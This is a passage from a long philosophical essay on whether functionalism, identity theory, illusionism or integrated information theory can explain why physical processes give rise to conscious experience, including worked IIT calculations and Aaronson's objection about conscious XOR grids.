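2. The firing of C-fibres plays the pain role in human beings. Physiologists have to discover this.
3. Therefore, in human beings, pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Lewis compared pain to the unlocked state of a bicycle's combination lock. A lock is unlocked when it is in whatever state lets it open when pulled. In one make of lock, it is in that state when the slots in a row of discs line up. Once we see why aligned slots let the lock open, it would be odd to ask why the lock is unlocked when they are aligned.

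Under Lewis's definition, we can also settle whether Levine's hydraulic aliens feel pain just by finding out whether the opening of D-valves plays the pain role in them. He accepted that pain could have been a state other than C-fibre firing, since something else could have played the role.

Nobody has produced a complete definition of pain, but analytic functionalists may not need one. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, make a similar point about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. We can see that Smith's conclusion is true but that he doesn't know it, even though philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge. Similarly, someone might be able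 to recognise pain from a full enough description of its role. Chalmers and Jackson accept that if facts about experience did follow from physical facts in this way, physics would explain experience for much the same reason that it explains water.

Facts about experience do not seem to follow from facts about functional organisation. A person who knows everything about how H₂O behaves cannot coherently suppose that there is no water in the sea. But we seem able to suppose that a creature has a state with all the causes and effects of pain and feels nothing. Even some materialists think that defining pain by its causes and effects misdescribes our concept of it. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, points out that people who have had an experience can think about it directly, in terms of what it is like. For example, someone who has had toothache can think about that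 feeling without knowing its causes or effects.

Analytic functionalists reply that we can be wrong about what we can conceive. A person may think they can conceive of a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. Lewis also argued that when the scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision sees red for the first time, she learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red.

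Armstrong tried to explain why the role seems to leave something out. He described a stage illusion in which a woman stands against a black background with a black cloth over her head. The audience does not see her head, and so thinks it sees that she has no head. Similarly, introspection does not show us that pain is a brain process, and so we think it shows us that pain is not one.

This explains how we could be mistaken, but gives no reason to think that "pain" names a role. Nobody has derived the feeling of pain from its role in the way that mathematicians have proved there is no largest prime. Analytic functionalism would deal with the missing link more completely than any other form of functionalism, but it relies on a claim about meaning that many materialists reject.

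### Do identities need an explanation?

Papineau thinks materialists can do without that claim. Scientists might discover that pain is a certain state, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, even if the word "pain" gave no clue to it. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Papineau thinks it makes no more sense to ask why pain is the state it is. He doesn't say which state this is. It could be the firing of C-fibres or, as a functionalist would say, the more general state of having *some* state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance.

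Papineau thinks we keep asking the question because we never really believe that experiences are brain processes. He notes that self-described materialists often say that brain processes "generate" experience or "give rise to" it. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H₂O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. Anyone who knows that Cicero and Tully were the same man also finds it absurd to suppose that Cicero could have existed without Tully. But a materialist who says that pain is C-fibre firing does not find it absurd, at least at first, to suppose that C-fibres could fire without pain. Papineau concludes that such a materialist still thinks of pain and the firing as two things.

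If nobody can explain an identity, we need some other reason to accept it. *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris, 2011) reports Block's reason, which is that identities let us explain things we could not explain otherwise. Suppose physicists have shown why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their average energy falls. This explains why cooling water makes it freeze, provided that water is H₂O, temperature is average molecular energy and freezing is the formation of a lattice. In the same way, if experience is a functional state, an account of what that state does will also explain what experience does.

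Jaegwon Kim, who had argued in 1966 that it is nonsense to ask why pain is a certain brain state, later attacked this defence, objecting that an identity only lets us describe the same fact in different words. If pain is C-fibre firing, there is no correlation between two things to explain, and once we have explained the firing, nothing further needs explaining. Block replied that what counts as an explanation depends on how we describe the fact. Someone can know that a pond has frozen without knowing that its molecules have formed a lattice. That person can learn why the lattice formed and still not know why the pond froze, until they learn that freezing is the formation of the lattice.

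Morris finds a tension between Block's reply and the claim that identities have no explanation. If an identity can explain something by taking us from one description to another, then two identities can explain a third. For instance, if Twain was Samuel Langhorne, and Langhorne was Clemens, these two facts explain why Twain was Clemens. Identity theorists also cannot say that identities lack explanations because they are necessary, since mathematicians explain necessary truths. But Morris thinks identity theorists can concede that some identities have explanations, because such explanations are not deep and the lack of one is no reason to doubt that an identity is true.

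Chalmers and Jackson have a more serious objection to the comparison with Mark Twain. Someone who knows that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, that he published it as "Mark Twain", and that our use of the name goes back to him can work out that Clemens was Twain. Likewise, someone who knew everything about DNA and its part in reproduction could work out that genes are DNA. But nobody could work out in this way that pain is a certain state. Scientists would have to infer the identity from a correlation and then use it, unexplained, to explain facts about experience. Chalmers and Jackson point out that a dualist uses a basic psychophysical law in the same way.

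Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argue that truths about water do not follow from physics by reasoning alone either, yet water is still physical. Papineau gives a simpler example. No amount of physics implies that today is Tuesday, and nobody finds this mysterious. Chalmers and Jackson reply that physics is like a map, and that we need only add a "you are here" marker to work out the day. Such a marker does not help with pain, because someone who knew exactly where and when they were could still wonder why their C-fibre firing hurt.

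Polger thinks comparing the identity theory with dualism is gratuitous, because the two views share only their denial of a logical connection between sensations and brain processes. He is right that they disagree about what exists, since a dualist believes in two properties and an identity theorist in one. But the critics of the threshold theory asked for an explanation, and Chalmers and Jackson seem to be right that someone who accepts the identity understands no better than a dualist why the state feels like anything.

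Levine agrees that it makes no sense to explain why a thing is itself. But he thinks that when someone seems to ask why a true identity holds, they are really asking how one thing can have two very different properties. For example, if we find it hard to believe that the man in front of us is the small boy we met twenty years ago, we are puzzled by how the same person could have been so different. It also makes sense to ask why pain is a particular brain state, which suggests to Levine that the feeling and the brain state involve different properties. He calls identities of this kind "gappy".

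Levine did not originally think that this refuted materialism. His paper *On Leaving Out What It's Like* distinguishes two ways a theory can leave experience out. It can omit experience from what exists, or it can include experience but fail to explain it. He argued that our ability to conceive of the physical facts without the feeling shows only the second failure. Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that he has since moved towards strong emergence.

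If Morris is right that we can sensibly ask for an explanation of any identity, our being able to ask for one about pain is no special objection to materialism. But people stop asking about water once they know the chemistry, and they go on asking about pain when they know the physiology. Papineau accepts this difference and attributes it to our intuition that dualism is true, which he argues is no evidence for dualism. If physical events have only physical causes, as he and many dualists believe, a non-physical feeling could never cause anyone to say or believe that it exists. People would find dualism just as convincing if it were false. This is a strong argument against dualists who share his assumption, but it does not explain where the intuition comes from.

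### Why would a true identity seem arbitrary?

Some materialists look for the source of the intuition in our concepts. A *phenomenal concept* is one we use when we think about an experience in terms of how it feels. Materialists who adopt the *phenomenal concept strategy* argue that these concepts work in an unusual way, so that a physical description of an experience will always seem to leave the feeling out, even if the experience is physical. If they can also explain in physical terms why people have these concepts, they can explain why there seems to be a gap without having to close it.

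Philosophers have made several proposals about what is unusual about phenomenal concepts. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) describes Brian Loar's, which compares them to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Others compare them to the word "now". Someone could know the complete history of the world and still not know what time it is now, even though that history includes the present moment.

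Papineau's own proposal is that we think about an experience much as we quote words, using a term of the form "the experience: —" and filling the blank with the experience itself or an imagined copy of it. When we consider whether seeing red is a certain activity in the visual cortex, we tend to imagine red when we think of seeing red, but not when we think of the cortical activity. The description of the activity therefore seems to leave the experience out. This is a mistake, because a phrase can refer to an experience without producing one.

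Pär Sundström found an awkward case for this account. Suppose someone tells us that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient experience at the moment. We may imagine red when we think of "the experience of seeing red" but not when we think of "John's most salient experience", yet we are not tempted to say that the two must be different. Papineau replies that we may imagine red in the second case too, without realising it, and says experiments on this would be useful.

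Chalmers thinks that no version of the strategy can work. He asks whether a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, would have the unusual feature that materialists attribute to our concepts. His argument is a dilemma:

1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person whose concepts lack the feature, or we cannot.
2. If we can, then the physical facts do not explain why our concepts have it.
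3. If we cannot, then zombies' concepts have the feature too.
4. But zombies are not in our position. We know that we have experience, and when a zombie forms the corresponding belief, it is wrong.
5. So if zombies' concepts have the feature, it cannot explain the position we are in.
6. Therefore either the physical facts do not explain the feature, or the feature does not explain our position.

Suppose the feature is that phenomenal concepts work like "now". A zombie scientist who left a black-and-white room and saw a tomato could think "I am in *this* state now", so her concepts would have the feature. But Chalmers says she would not learn what it is like to see red, whereas a human scientist would. Suppose instead that the feature is direct acquaintance with the experience. This might account for what the human scientist learns, but then we would have to explain acquaintance in physical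 terms, which is as hard as explaining experience.

Most critics of the dilemma reject step 4. Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet agree that the zombie's belief would be true and as well justified as ours, although about something different. Chalmers answers with an imaginary debate between two zombies. One claims that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function, and the other denies it. The second seems to be right, but Balog would have to say that it is wrong.

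Chalmers's verdict on this debate is natural, but it depends on how we interpret the words of zombies, which materialists think could not exist. Materialists of this kind admit that zombies are conceivable, though, so they can't refuse to discuss them. Levine is also unconvinced by the strategy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quality and Content*, he doesn't think it explains how physicalists can live with the gap.

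### Does anything switch on or off?

People who worry about the sudden switch think of experience as a light that is either on or off. *Illusionists* say there is no such light. They accept that people see colours and suffer pain, if this means being in states that guide behaviour, memory and speech. But they deny that these states also have the felt qualities that seem so hard to explain, and hold that introspection misleads us into believing that they do.

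In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish compares experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Investigators who saw a convincing demonstration could accept that the power is real and add something new to science. They could also accept it but try to explain it with existing science, or they could suspect a trick and try to find out how it works. Chalmers takes the first approach to experience and Papineau takes the second. Frankish and the philosopher Daniel Dennett take the third, so they try to explain why we are so sure that we have experiences with felt qualities.

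Many people think that illusionism refutes itself. A straight stick in water can look bent, but its looking bent is an experience. Similarly, they argue, if it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain. Illusionists answer that "seems" can refer to a judgement, not only a feeling. A brain could represent its own states as having felt qualities, and its owner could sincerely report them, even if the states had no such qualities. Schwitzgebel's simple model of introspection, in which one part of the brain reports an experience of red whenever it receives the right signal from another, shows how this might happen.

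The answer removes the contradiction, but it does not make illusionism easy to believe. Chalmers objects that explaining why people say they have experiences does not explain the experiences themselves. Illusionists would say that he assumes what they deny. Still, few people with a migraine will agree that they only judge that something hurts. Illusionists can reply that they expect this reaction, because a weak illusion would not have puzzled philosophers for so long. But they must then explain in detail how a brain produces such a powerful illusion, and so far they have only sketches.

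Dennett replaces the picture of a light with a comparison to fame. In *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2001), he says that many processes in the brain compete for influence, and that the conscious contents are the ones that go on to affect memory, speech, mood and action. Having this wide influence is what it is for a content to be conscious, just as being known to millions is what it is to be famous, and neither causes a further event. Dennett imagines a first-time novelist with a magazine cover and a television appearance already arranged. An earthquake then destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. The novelist never becomes famous, although he and his book are just as they would have been without the earthquake.

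Fame has no exact starting point. Nobody thinks that the millionth reader made a novelist famous, and we do not need a law of nature to specify where fame begins. If consciousness is like this, there may be no exact moment when it begins and no smallest system that has it. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett applies this idea to masking experiments, in which people report the second of two shapes but not the first. He argues that nothing in the brain or in the person's experience settles whether they saw the first shape for an instant and forgot it or never saw it, and that there is no further fact to find.

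Fame consists entirely in what other people know and do. A headache seems different, because it could apparently hurt for a moment without affecting the rest of the brain. Lamme's theory allows for this in the case of seeing, since it ties seeing to feedback within the visual areas, with or without wide influence. A defender of Dennett can reply that such a headache would leave no memory, affect no one's mood and prompt no complaint, so its owner could never tell it from no headache at all. But that doesn't show that it didn't hurt. The comparison with fame removes the sudden switch only for people who already agree that a headache is nothing more than its effects.

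### Organisation as a matter of law

Chalmers agrees with other functionalists that the right organisation is enough for experience, but thinks it is enough only because of the laws of nature. He calls his view *non-reductive functionalism*.

Chalmers accepts that the link between organisation and experience is brute at some level, and claims only that it holds. This is a reply to the objection that functionalism must be false because functionalists cannot explain the link. Chalmers and Jackson add that laws connecting organisation to experience still allow a kind of explanation, because a description of a person's brain together with the laws would imply what the person was experiencing.

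If organisation and experience are separate, a critic can ask why the law linking experience to the physical world should concern organisation rather than, say, living cells. Lewis thinks the meaning of "pain" settles this, but Chalmers needs evidence. He relies mainly on his argument about replacing neurons one at a time, which people can resist if they think experience might fade or stop without any change in behaviour.

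Chalmers also gives up functionalism's account of how feelings cause behaviour, which attracts many people to the view. Armstrong and Lewis identify pain with the state that makes a person pull a hand out of the fire. Chalmers holds that the brain's organisation already accounts for the movement, and that a law of nature links the feeling to that organisation. His suggestion that experience is what physical things are like in themselves might let the feeling help cause the movement, but it is far more speculative than the functionalism it would support.

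### From a bare number to a role

None of these functionalists would accept the threshold theory as it stands. "Experience" does not *mean* "a million recurrently connected units firing at 40 hertz", since people talked about their experiences long before anyone had heard of neurons. An illusionist would ask what firing at that rate makes a system believe about itself. Chalmers would say the theory's law is too complicated to be basic.

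An identity theorist could accept a numerical threshold, but should be uneasy about it. Gold is the element with 79 protons, and it makes no sense to ask why gold doesn't have 78, because an atom with 78 is platinum. In the same way, the theorist could say that firing at 39 hertz is a different state from firing at 40. But chemists can explain why one more proton makes gold behave differently from platinum. The threshold theory includes nothing that a system can do at 40 hertz but not at 39.

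A functionalist can repair the threshold theory by asking what function its numbers serve. Suppose experience requires a system to keep information for a while and make it available to many other processes. Both requirements could produce numbers like those in the theory.

- *Remembering.* Suppose a signal leaves a trace in a unit that halves every 25 milliseconds, and that the next signal has to arrive while at least half the trace remains. Then signals must arrive at least 40 times a second, or the loop will lose the information.
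- *Broadcasting.* Suppose each unit is unreliable and passes on the right message only 60% of the time, so that a receiving process has to go by the majority of a bundle. With 10 independent units, the right message fails to win a majority about 37% of the time. With 100 units, it fails about 3% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does. A system that broadcasts reliably to 1,000 processes, with a bundle of 1,000 units for each, therefore needs a million.

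The numbers are no longer arbitrary or universal. If a trace in some other material halved every 50 milliseconds, 20 hertz would be enough. More reliable units could work in smaller bundles. This suits functionalists, who never thought that the material mattered, but it means no particular rate or number belongs in their theory. Most of the sudden switch also disappears, because shrinking a bundle from 1,000 units to 999 will hardly ever affect the receiving process. The memory could still fail abruptly, but we would understand that this happens because a loop that runs slightly too slowly loses all its information.

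Papineau explains what this kind of repair achieves. If pain is the general state of having some state that plays a certain role, then we can explain why C-fibre firing gives a person pain by showing that it plays the role. Scientists could have discovered that pain is this general state, and the explanation would work just as well as if the word "pain" meant it. For the threshold theory, the explanation would be:

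1. A million units in loops, firing at 40 hertz, can keep information and make it widely available.
2. Any system that keeps information and makes it widely available has experience.
3. Therefore a million units in loops, firing at 40 hertz, have experience.

Engineers and physiologists could establish the first premise. Different kinds of functionalists understand the second premise differently, so a critic has to ask each kind a different question.

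| Reply | What the second premise becomes | What a critic can still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Experience" means information that a system keeps and makes widely available. | Is that really what the word means? |
| Identity | Scientists have found that experience is this availability. | Why does the identity not follow from the other facts, as it does with water? |
| Illusionism | Such a system can come to believe that it has experience. | Is the belief false when someone is in pain? |
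| Law | Such a system has experience by a law of nature. | Why is there such a law? |

Functionalists also have to say how much memory the role requires and how widely the system must broadcast information. If any amount is enough, a handful of neurons will qualify, as the small network argument shows. If the system must remember and broadcast as well as a human brain does, we can ask why human performance should be the standard, and the problem of an arbitrary value arises again in defining the role.

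Dennett can answer that there is no exact amount of memory or broadcasting that makes a creature conscious, just as there is no exact number of readers that makes a novelist famous. Lewis can say that ordinary words like "pain" have vague boundaries. But functionalists who think there is always a fact about whether a creature feels anything, whatever we choose to call it, need there to be an exact amount set by nature. They cannot work out that amount from the idea of memory or broadcasting alone.

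## Does integrated information theory supply the missing explanation?

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, start from features that they think every experience has and ask what a physical system would need to account for them. They conclude that an experience is identical to a particular structure of causes and effects. Functionalists, by contrast, start from what a system does, and then have to explain why doing it should feel like anything. Critics of the threshold theory can ask what its million units have to do with feeling. IIT's supporters hope they have already answered the similar question about their own conditions, because they took those conditions from experience.

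### From axioms to postulates

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin with *axioms*, claims about experience that they regard as undeniable. Suppose someone wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, the bed and their own body. They cannot doubt that they are having an experience, because the doubt would be an experience too. IIT makes five further claims about any experience and pairs each with a *postulate*, a requirement on the physical system. "Physical" here means only that a thing can affect something and that something can affect it.

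| Axiom | What it claims about an experience | What the physical units must do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It exists. | Have causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it. | Have causes and effects among themselves |
| Information | It is this particular experience. | Pick out one particular past state and one future state |
| Integration | It is a single whole. | Do this as a whole, in a way that separated parts could not |
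| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no less and no more. | Form one definite set, with definite borders |
| Composition | It has parts that stand in relations, as when the body is on the bed. | Have subsets with their own causes and effects, which overlap |

*Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) explains the axioms by what they exclude. For instance, an experience cannot be for no one, and it cannot be several experiences at once. Tononi and Koch illustrate the second point with the word HONEYMOON on a blank page. Seeing it differs from seeing HONEY on the left and, separately, MOON on the right.

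Albantakis and colleagues leave space, the flow of time, moods and the sense of self off the list because we can conceive of an experience without them, and because people report such experiences in dreams, in meditation or under drugs. They think the list is complete, so they hold that meeting all the postulates is enough for a system to have experience.

The theory has changed several times. In version 3.0, from 2014, one number, Φ, determined both which units have an experience and how much experience they have. Version 4.0 uses a new number, *system integrated information* (φₛ), to determine which units have an experience, and keeps Φ to measure how much they have. William Marshall and colleagues have since worked on how to choose the size of the units and the length of the time steps within the theory.

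### How to calculate φₛ and Φ

One of the published examples is simple enough to work through by hand. Six units form a ring, and each can be on or off. At every step, each unit copies the last state of the unit before it, and gets it right with a probability of 0.982. Only one unit is on at present. The calculation of φₛ goes like this:

1. *Perturb.* Put the ring into each of its 64 possible states and find the probability of every state that could follow.
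2. *Find the effect.* The likeliest next state is the present pattern moved along by one place. This happens if all six units copy correctly, which has a probability of 0.982⁶, or about 0.897. If the present state made no difference, the probability would be 1/64.
3. *Cut.* Divide the ring into two arcs of three units, and replace the two signals that pass between the arcs with coin tosses. Two units are now right only half the time, so the probability of the same next state falls to 0.982⁴ × 0.5², or about 0.233.
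4. *Measure the loss.* This is 0.897 × log₂(0.897/0.233), or about 1.74.
5. *Repeat for causes.* Do the same for the ring's likeliest previous state, and keep the smaller of the two results. In this ring they are equal.

The third step should use the ring's weakest point, so to compare cuts, the theory divides each loss by the number of connections that a cut of that shape could sever. Two arcs of three units could have up to 18 connections between them, nine in each direction. Separating one unit from the other five causes the same loss but could sever only ten connections, so the cut into equal arcs counts as weaker. Replacing only one of the two signals ties with replacing both, and the theory then uses the larger loss.

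The next step is to find which units belong together. In a second example, Albantakis and colleagues consider three interacting units, A, B and C. The φₛ is 0.06 for A alone, 0.17 for A and B together, and 0.13 for all three. A and B therefore form a *complex*, a set of units with a higher φₛ than any set that overlaps with it. According to the theory, this complex has an experience but the set of three does not.

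Finally, Φ measures how rich the complex's structure is. It is the sum of contributions from subsets of units that have causes and effects of their own, and from overlaps between these causes and effects. In the ring, each of the six units contributes about 0.956. Larger groups contribute nothing, because their effects are just those of their members. Each of the four overlaps contributes about 0.478, so Φ is 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478, or about 7.65.

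Another network has the same number of units as the ring, in the same state, but its units have varied cross-connections. It has 24 contributing subsets and more than 600,000 overlaps, and its Φ is 6,747, almost 900 times the ring's.

### Why the cerebellum scores so low

A network with weak points splits into several complexes. Albantakis and colleagues also describe six units arranged as three pairs, connected strongly within each pair and weakly between pairs. Cutting the connections between pairs makes very little difference, so the six units do not form a complex, but each pair does. The cerebellum has a similar structure. Tononi and Koch describe it as a collection of small modules that process their inputs largely independently of one another. Under IIT, its neurons therefore form many tiny complexes. The cerebral cortex has specialised parts that interact quickly and strongly, which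 allows a large complex to form.

The same reasoning explains why experience fades in deep sleep even though the brain is still active. The anatomical connections in the cortex remain, but neurons enter a state in which signals from other regions have little effect on them. This gives the cortex weak points that it doesn't have when awake.

A feed-forward system as a whole has a φₛ of zero. Its later units cannot affect its earlier ones, so a cut that replaces signals from later units to earlier ones always loses nothing. A published example compares three devices that each count eight coins before opening a gate. Each has three on-off units and passes through eight states in turn. Two are complexes, with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64. In the third, one unit sends signals to the other two but receives none back, so φₛ is zero and the device splits into smaller complexes with hardly any experience.

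IIT's supporters think ordinary digital computers, like the feed-forward zombies in the unfolding argument, would experience nothing, or almost nothing, however intelligent their programs.

### How IIT answers the three complaints

The threshold theory does not explain why firing should be linked to experience. IIT's supporters reply that an experience *is* a complex's structure of causes and effects, not a further effect that the complex produces. They hold that every feature of one should correspond to a feature of the other.

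The most developed example concerns space. When we look at a blank wall, we can pick out any patch of it, and the patches overlap, touch or contain one another. In a flat grid of units, each linked to its neighbours, a connected group cannot be divided without cutting a link, so it has causes and effects of its own. A scattered group has none beyond those of its separate pieces. The 2026 assessment *Integrated information theory* reports that the connected groups overlap in exactly the same pattern as the patches of the wall. IIT theorists infer that the experience of space consists in the grid's causal structure. They explain the flow of time similarly, using a chain of units with signals running in one direction.

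IIT also has an answer to the complaint about the arbitrary value. Under the theory, any set of units with a φₛ above zero has some experience, provided that no overlapping set has a higher φₛ, so no particular number of units is required. The theory does not stipulate a rate such as 40 hertz either. In principle, researchers would try every time step, from microseconds to minutes, and use the one that gives the highest φₛ. Tononi and Koch expect that time step to be around a hundred milliseconds, because they think a single moment of experience lasts about that long.

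They expect experience to dwindle long before it disappears, rather than switch off suddenly. They compare it to heat. Matter one degree above absolute zero is extremely cold, but it still contains some heat. Someone who wakes from deep sleep and reports no experience may, while asleep, have had a few neurons with a very small Φ. Even a light sensor connected to a single memory element would have a trace of experience, with no content beyond "this rather than not this".

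These are advantages over the threshold theory. IIT also does better by Smart's standard for basic laws, since it applies to two units as well as to a brain and includes a rule for getting from one to the other. But the rule is complicated, because it involves comparing cuts and handling ties. It is hard to believe that such an elaborate rule is a basic law unless the axioms lead to it.

### Do the axioms lead to the postulates?

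Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the axioms to the postulates as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. The step also relies on assumptions that are not about experience, including that we can in principle account for everything physical in terms of the smallest units we can manipulate. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved that the axioms lead to these postulates and no others.

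The axiom that experience is unified seems to allow more than one physical interpretation. Suppose we agree that the sight of a room is a single whole. In IIT, this means that the system behind it must lose something whenever we cut it in two. But a theorist could instead require that a single electromagnetic field extend over the neurons, or that one workspace contain all the information. These are all kinds of physical unity, but they pick out different systems, and the axiom doesn't determine which kind is right.

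The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related objection in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014). He says that in the papers he read, Φ simply appeared after a general discussion of the postulates, and he asks why its definition kept changing if the postulates settled how to calculate it. Version 4.0 of the theory partly answers this, because its measure of information is the only one that satisfies three conditions, which its designers match to the postulates. But that measure is only one ingredient of the calculation, and *Integrated information theory* still lists proving that only one procedure is consistent with the axioms as a future challenge.

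In *On the Axiomatic Approach to the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that some of the theory's axioms are not self-evident, and that the self-evident ones do little to narrow down the possible theories. For example, it is hard to deny that my experience is the way it is, but this is true of everything, so it hardly tells us what a brain must be like. A reasonable person could deny a claim that does narrow the options, such as exclusion.

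The claim that the postulates are *sufficient* for experience has an even larger gap. Albantakis and colleagues argue that no other property is essential to experience, so nothing else can be required of the physical system. But the system has only physical counterparts of the properties in the axioms. A map can match the layout of a city's streets without being made of streets, and a structure of causes and effects could likewise match an experience in every detail without being an experience. To rule this out, IIT's supporters need the further premise that the experience and the structure are identical.

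Proponents of IIT could defend its identity claim as Papineau defends other identities, by saying that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. But that defence gives IIT no advantage over a functionalist identity. IIT's account of space does explain why each experience has its particular shape, which functionalists have mostly not addressed. It assumes, however, that the causal structure is an experience, so we can still ask why a grid of units with that structure should feel like anything. IIT has replaced the unexplained link between firing and experience with a link between causal structure and experience that is more general and has more detailed consequences, but is also unexplained.

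Federico Turkheimer and colleagues make a similar charge in *Conflicting Emergences* (2019). They class IIT among theories that rely on strong emergence, and contrast it with models of brain rhythms, where researchers can derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts. IIT's supporters would reject the label, since they deny that experience emerges from matter at all. The charge is wrong about Φ, which is weakly emergent, like liquidity, because anyone with enough computing power could calculate it from the units and their connections. But nobody could deduce from the units alone that a high Φ feels like something, so anyone who doubts the identity will still think that IIT leaves experience strongly emergent.

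### The conscious grid

Aaronson's best-known objection is that IIT implies the wrong things are conscious. He pointed out that some very simple circuits would have an enormous Φ if engineers made them large enough. His examples used XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. Wired together in the right pattern, these gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while only correcting errors on a disc.

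Tononi replied with an essay accepting the result. He added that the special wiring was unnecessary, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. Aaronson estimated that a grid of *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, so a grid of a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000, and a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. A single line of gates has a small Φ however long it is.

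Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as when Copernicus showed that the earth goes round the sun. Aaronson answered that we also need clear cases to establish what we are talking about. If a new thermometer indicated that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw it away, because "hot" means whatever boiling water has more of. He thinks we know in much the same way that people are conscious and grids are not.

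The comparison is only partly convincing. We can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, but each of us has experienced being only one conscious system, so nobody can check whether a grid feels anything. The belief that grids feel nothing may well be true, but it is an assumption.

Aaronson's complaint about double standards is stronger. Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the theory gives the cerebellum a low score, since neuroscientists agree that the cerebellum is not conscious. Aaronson asks why we may rely on general agreement about the cerebellum if we may not rely on general agreement that a grid is unconscious. The cerebellum might have a rich experience of its own that the rest of the brain has no access to. Patients who lose the cerebellum say that their experience is unchanged, and IIT's supporters can claim, more modestly, that the theory explains why the cerebellum is not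 part of the complex whose experience these patients are describing. That is a success for IIT, but it isn't evidence about whether other complexes have experiences, so it doesn't support the claim about grids.

Tononi also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid easier to accept. He said that when we stare at a blank wall, we are aware of a vast number of locations and where they lie relative to one another. He argued that something must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right causal relations to do so. Aaronson replied that we can't learn what it is like to be a wall from what it is like to see one. He added that we also see structure in a rope, whose points lie to the left and right of each other, yet according to IIT a row of gates has no experience.

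*Integrated information theory* offers a different defence, for a grid whose gates are all inactive. Such a grid would experience empty space, without objects, time or change. However large Φ became, the experience would be minimal because its contents would be simple and unvarying. This defence makes the result less shocking but gives up version 4.0's claim that Φ measures the quantity of experience. The paper also suggests that the grid would have an experience only when it was first assembled, and no more while it stayed inactive. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Albantakis and colleagues that a system in which nothing is happening may still be having an experience of "pure presence".

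### When one mind becomes two

IIT removes the sudden switch between some experience and none, but it introduces a sudden switch between one mind and two. Tononi and Koch imagine gradually weakening the nerve fibres, about 200 million of them, that connect the two halves of the brain. Suppose the whole brain starts with a value of 50, and each half would have a value of 40 on its own. As the fibres weaken, the value for the whole falls smoothly. When it drops from 40.1 to 39.9, one mind suddenly becomes two, because each half now has a higher value than the whole. Surgeons have cut these fibres in some patients with severe epilepsy, and Tononi and Koch believe that such patients have two minds, only one of which can usually speak.

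Koch describes the reverse case in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019). Engineers join two people's brains with more and more artificial fibres. For a long time there are still two people, who may influence each other's thoughts. Then one extra fibre raises the integrated information of the joined brains above that of either brain, and at that moment a single new mind replaces both existing ones.

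In these stories, the values change gradually, but the set of units with the highest value switches abruptly. No quantity jumps, so the stories do not conflict with Chalmers's claim that basic laws are continuous. In version 4.0, however, the amount of experience can also jump, because two sets can have the same φₛ and very different values of Φ. The two coin counters that are complexes, for example, both have a φₛ of 2, but one has nearly six times the Φ of the other. If the highest φₛ passed from a set with a rich structure to one with a sparse structure, most of the experience would disappear at once.

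All of this follows from exclusion, which IIT's supporters defend in several ways. Albantakis and colleagues appeal to a principle that "what exists is what exists the most". By this principle, the best candidate for a single thing among several overlapping sets is the one that is hardest to divide. Tononi and Koch appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that we should not assume more things exist than we need to. They say that if a neuron belonged to many overlapping minds, we would be counting the difference it makes many times over.

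Exclusion also explains why the billions of small looped networks in a brain do not each have their own experience. It gives IIT an answer to the combination problem too, because it specifies when a larger subject replaces smaller ones.

These are good reasons to want the rule to be true, but weaker reasons to think it is. Outside the study of consciousness, overlapping things exist without difficulty. A team and its midfield both exist, and we can credit a goal to both without counting it twice. The axiom gives little help either. I may be able to tell by introspection that my experience has certain contents and no others, but I can't tell that my neurons don't also belong to some other subject. *Integrated information theory* concedes that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, but considers the axiom a reasonable assumption.

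The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch pointed out in 2019 that exclusion seems to conflict with intrinsicality. Under exclusion, whether a set of neurons has an experience depends partly on what surrounds it. In Koch's story, new connections elsewhere could raise the value for the joined brains, and a person whose own brain had not changed would cease to exist as a separate subject. The 2026 assessment replies that intrinsicality means only that an experience does not depend on an outside observer's point of view, and that surrounding matter may still affect it. This removes the contradiction, but it is just as strange that a mind could disappear when nothing inside it had changed.

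### Neurons that could have fired

Under IIT, a neuron can contribute to experience without firing. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five units that is in one state throughout, except for unit E:

| Unit E | Units in the complex | Subsets with their own causes and effects | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 5 | 21 | 10.79 |
| Off, but able to switch on | 5 | a similar number | somewhat higher |
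| Fixed permanently off | 4 | 14 | 3.31 |

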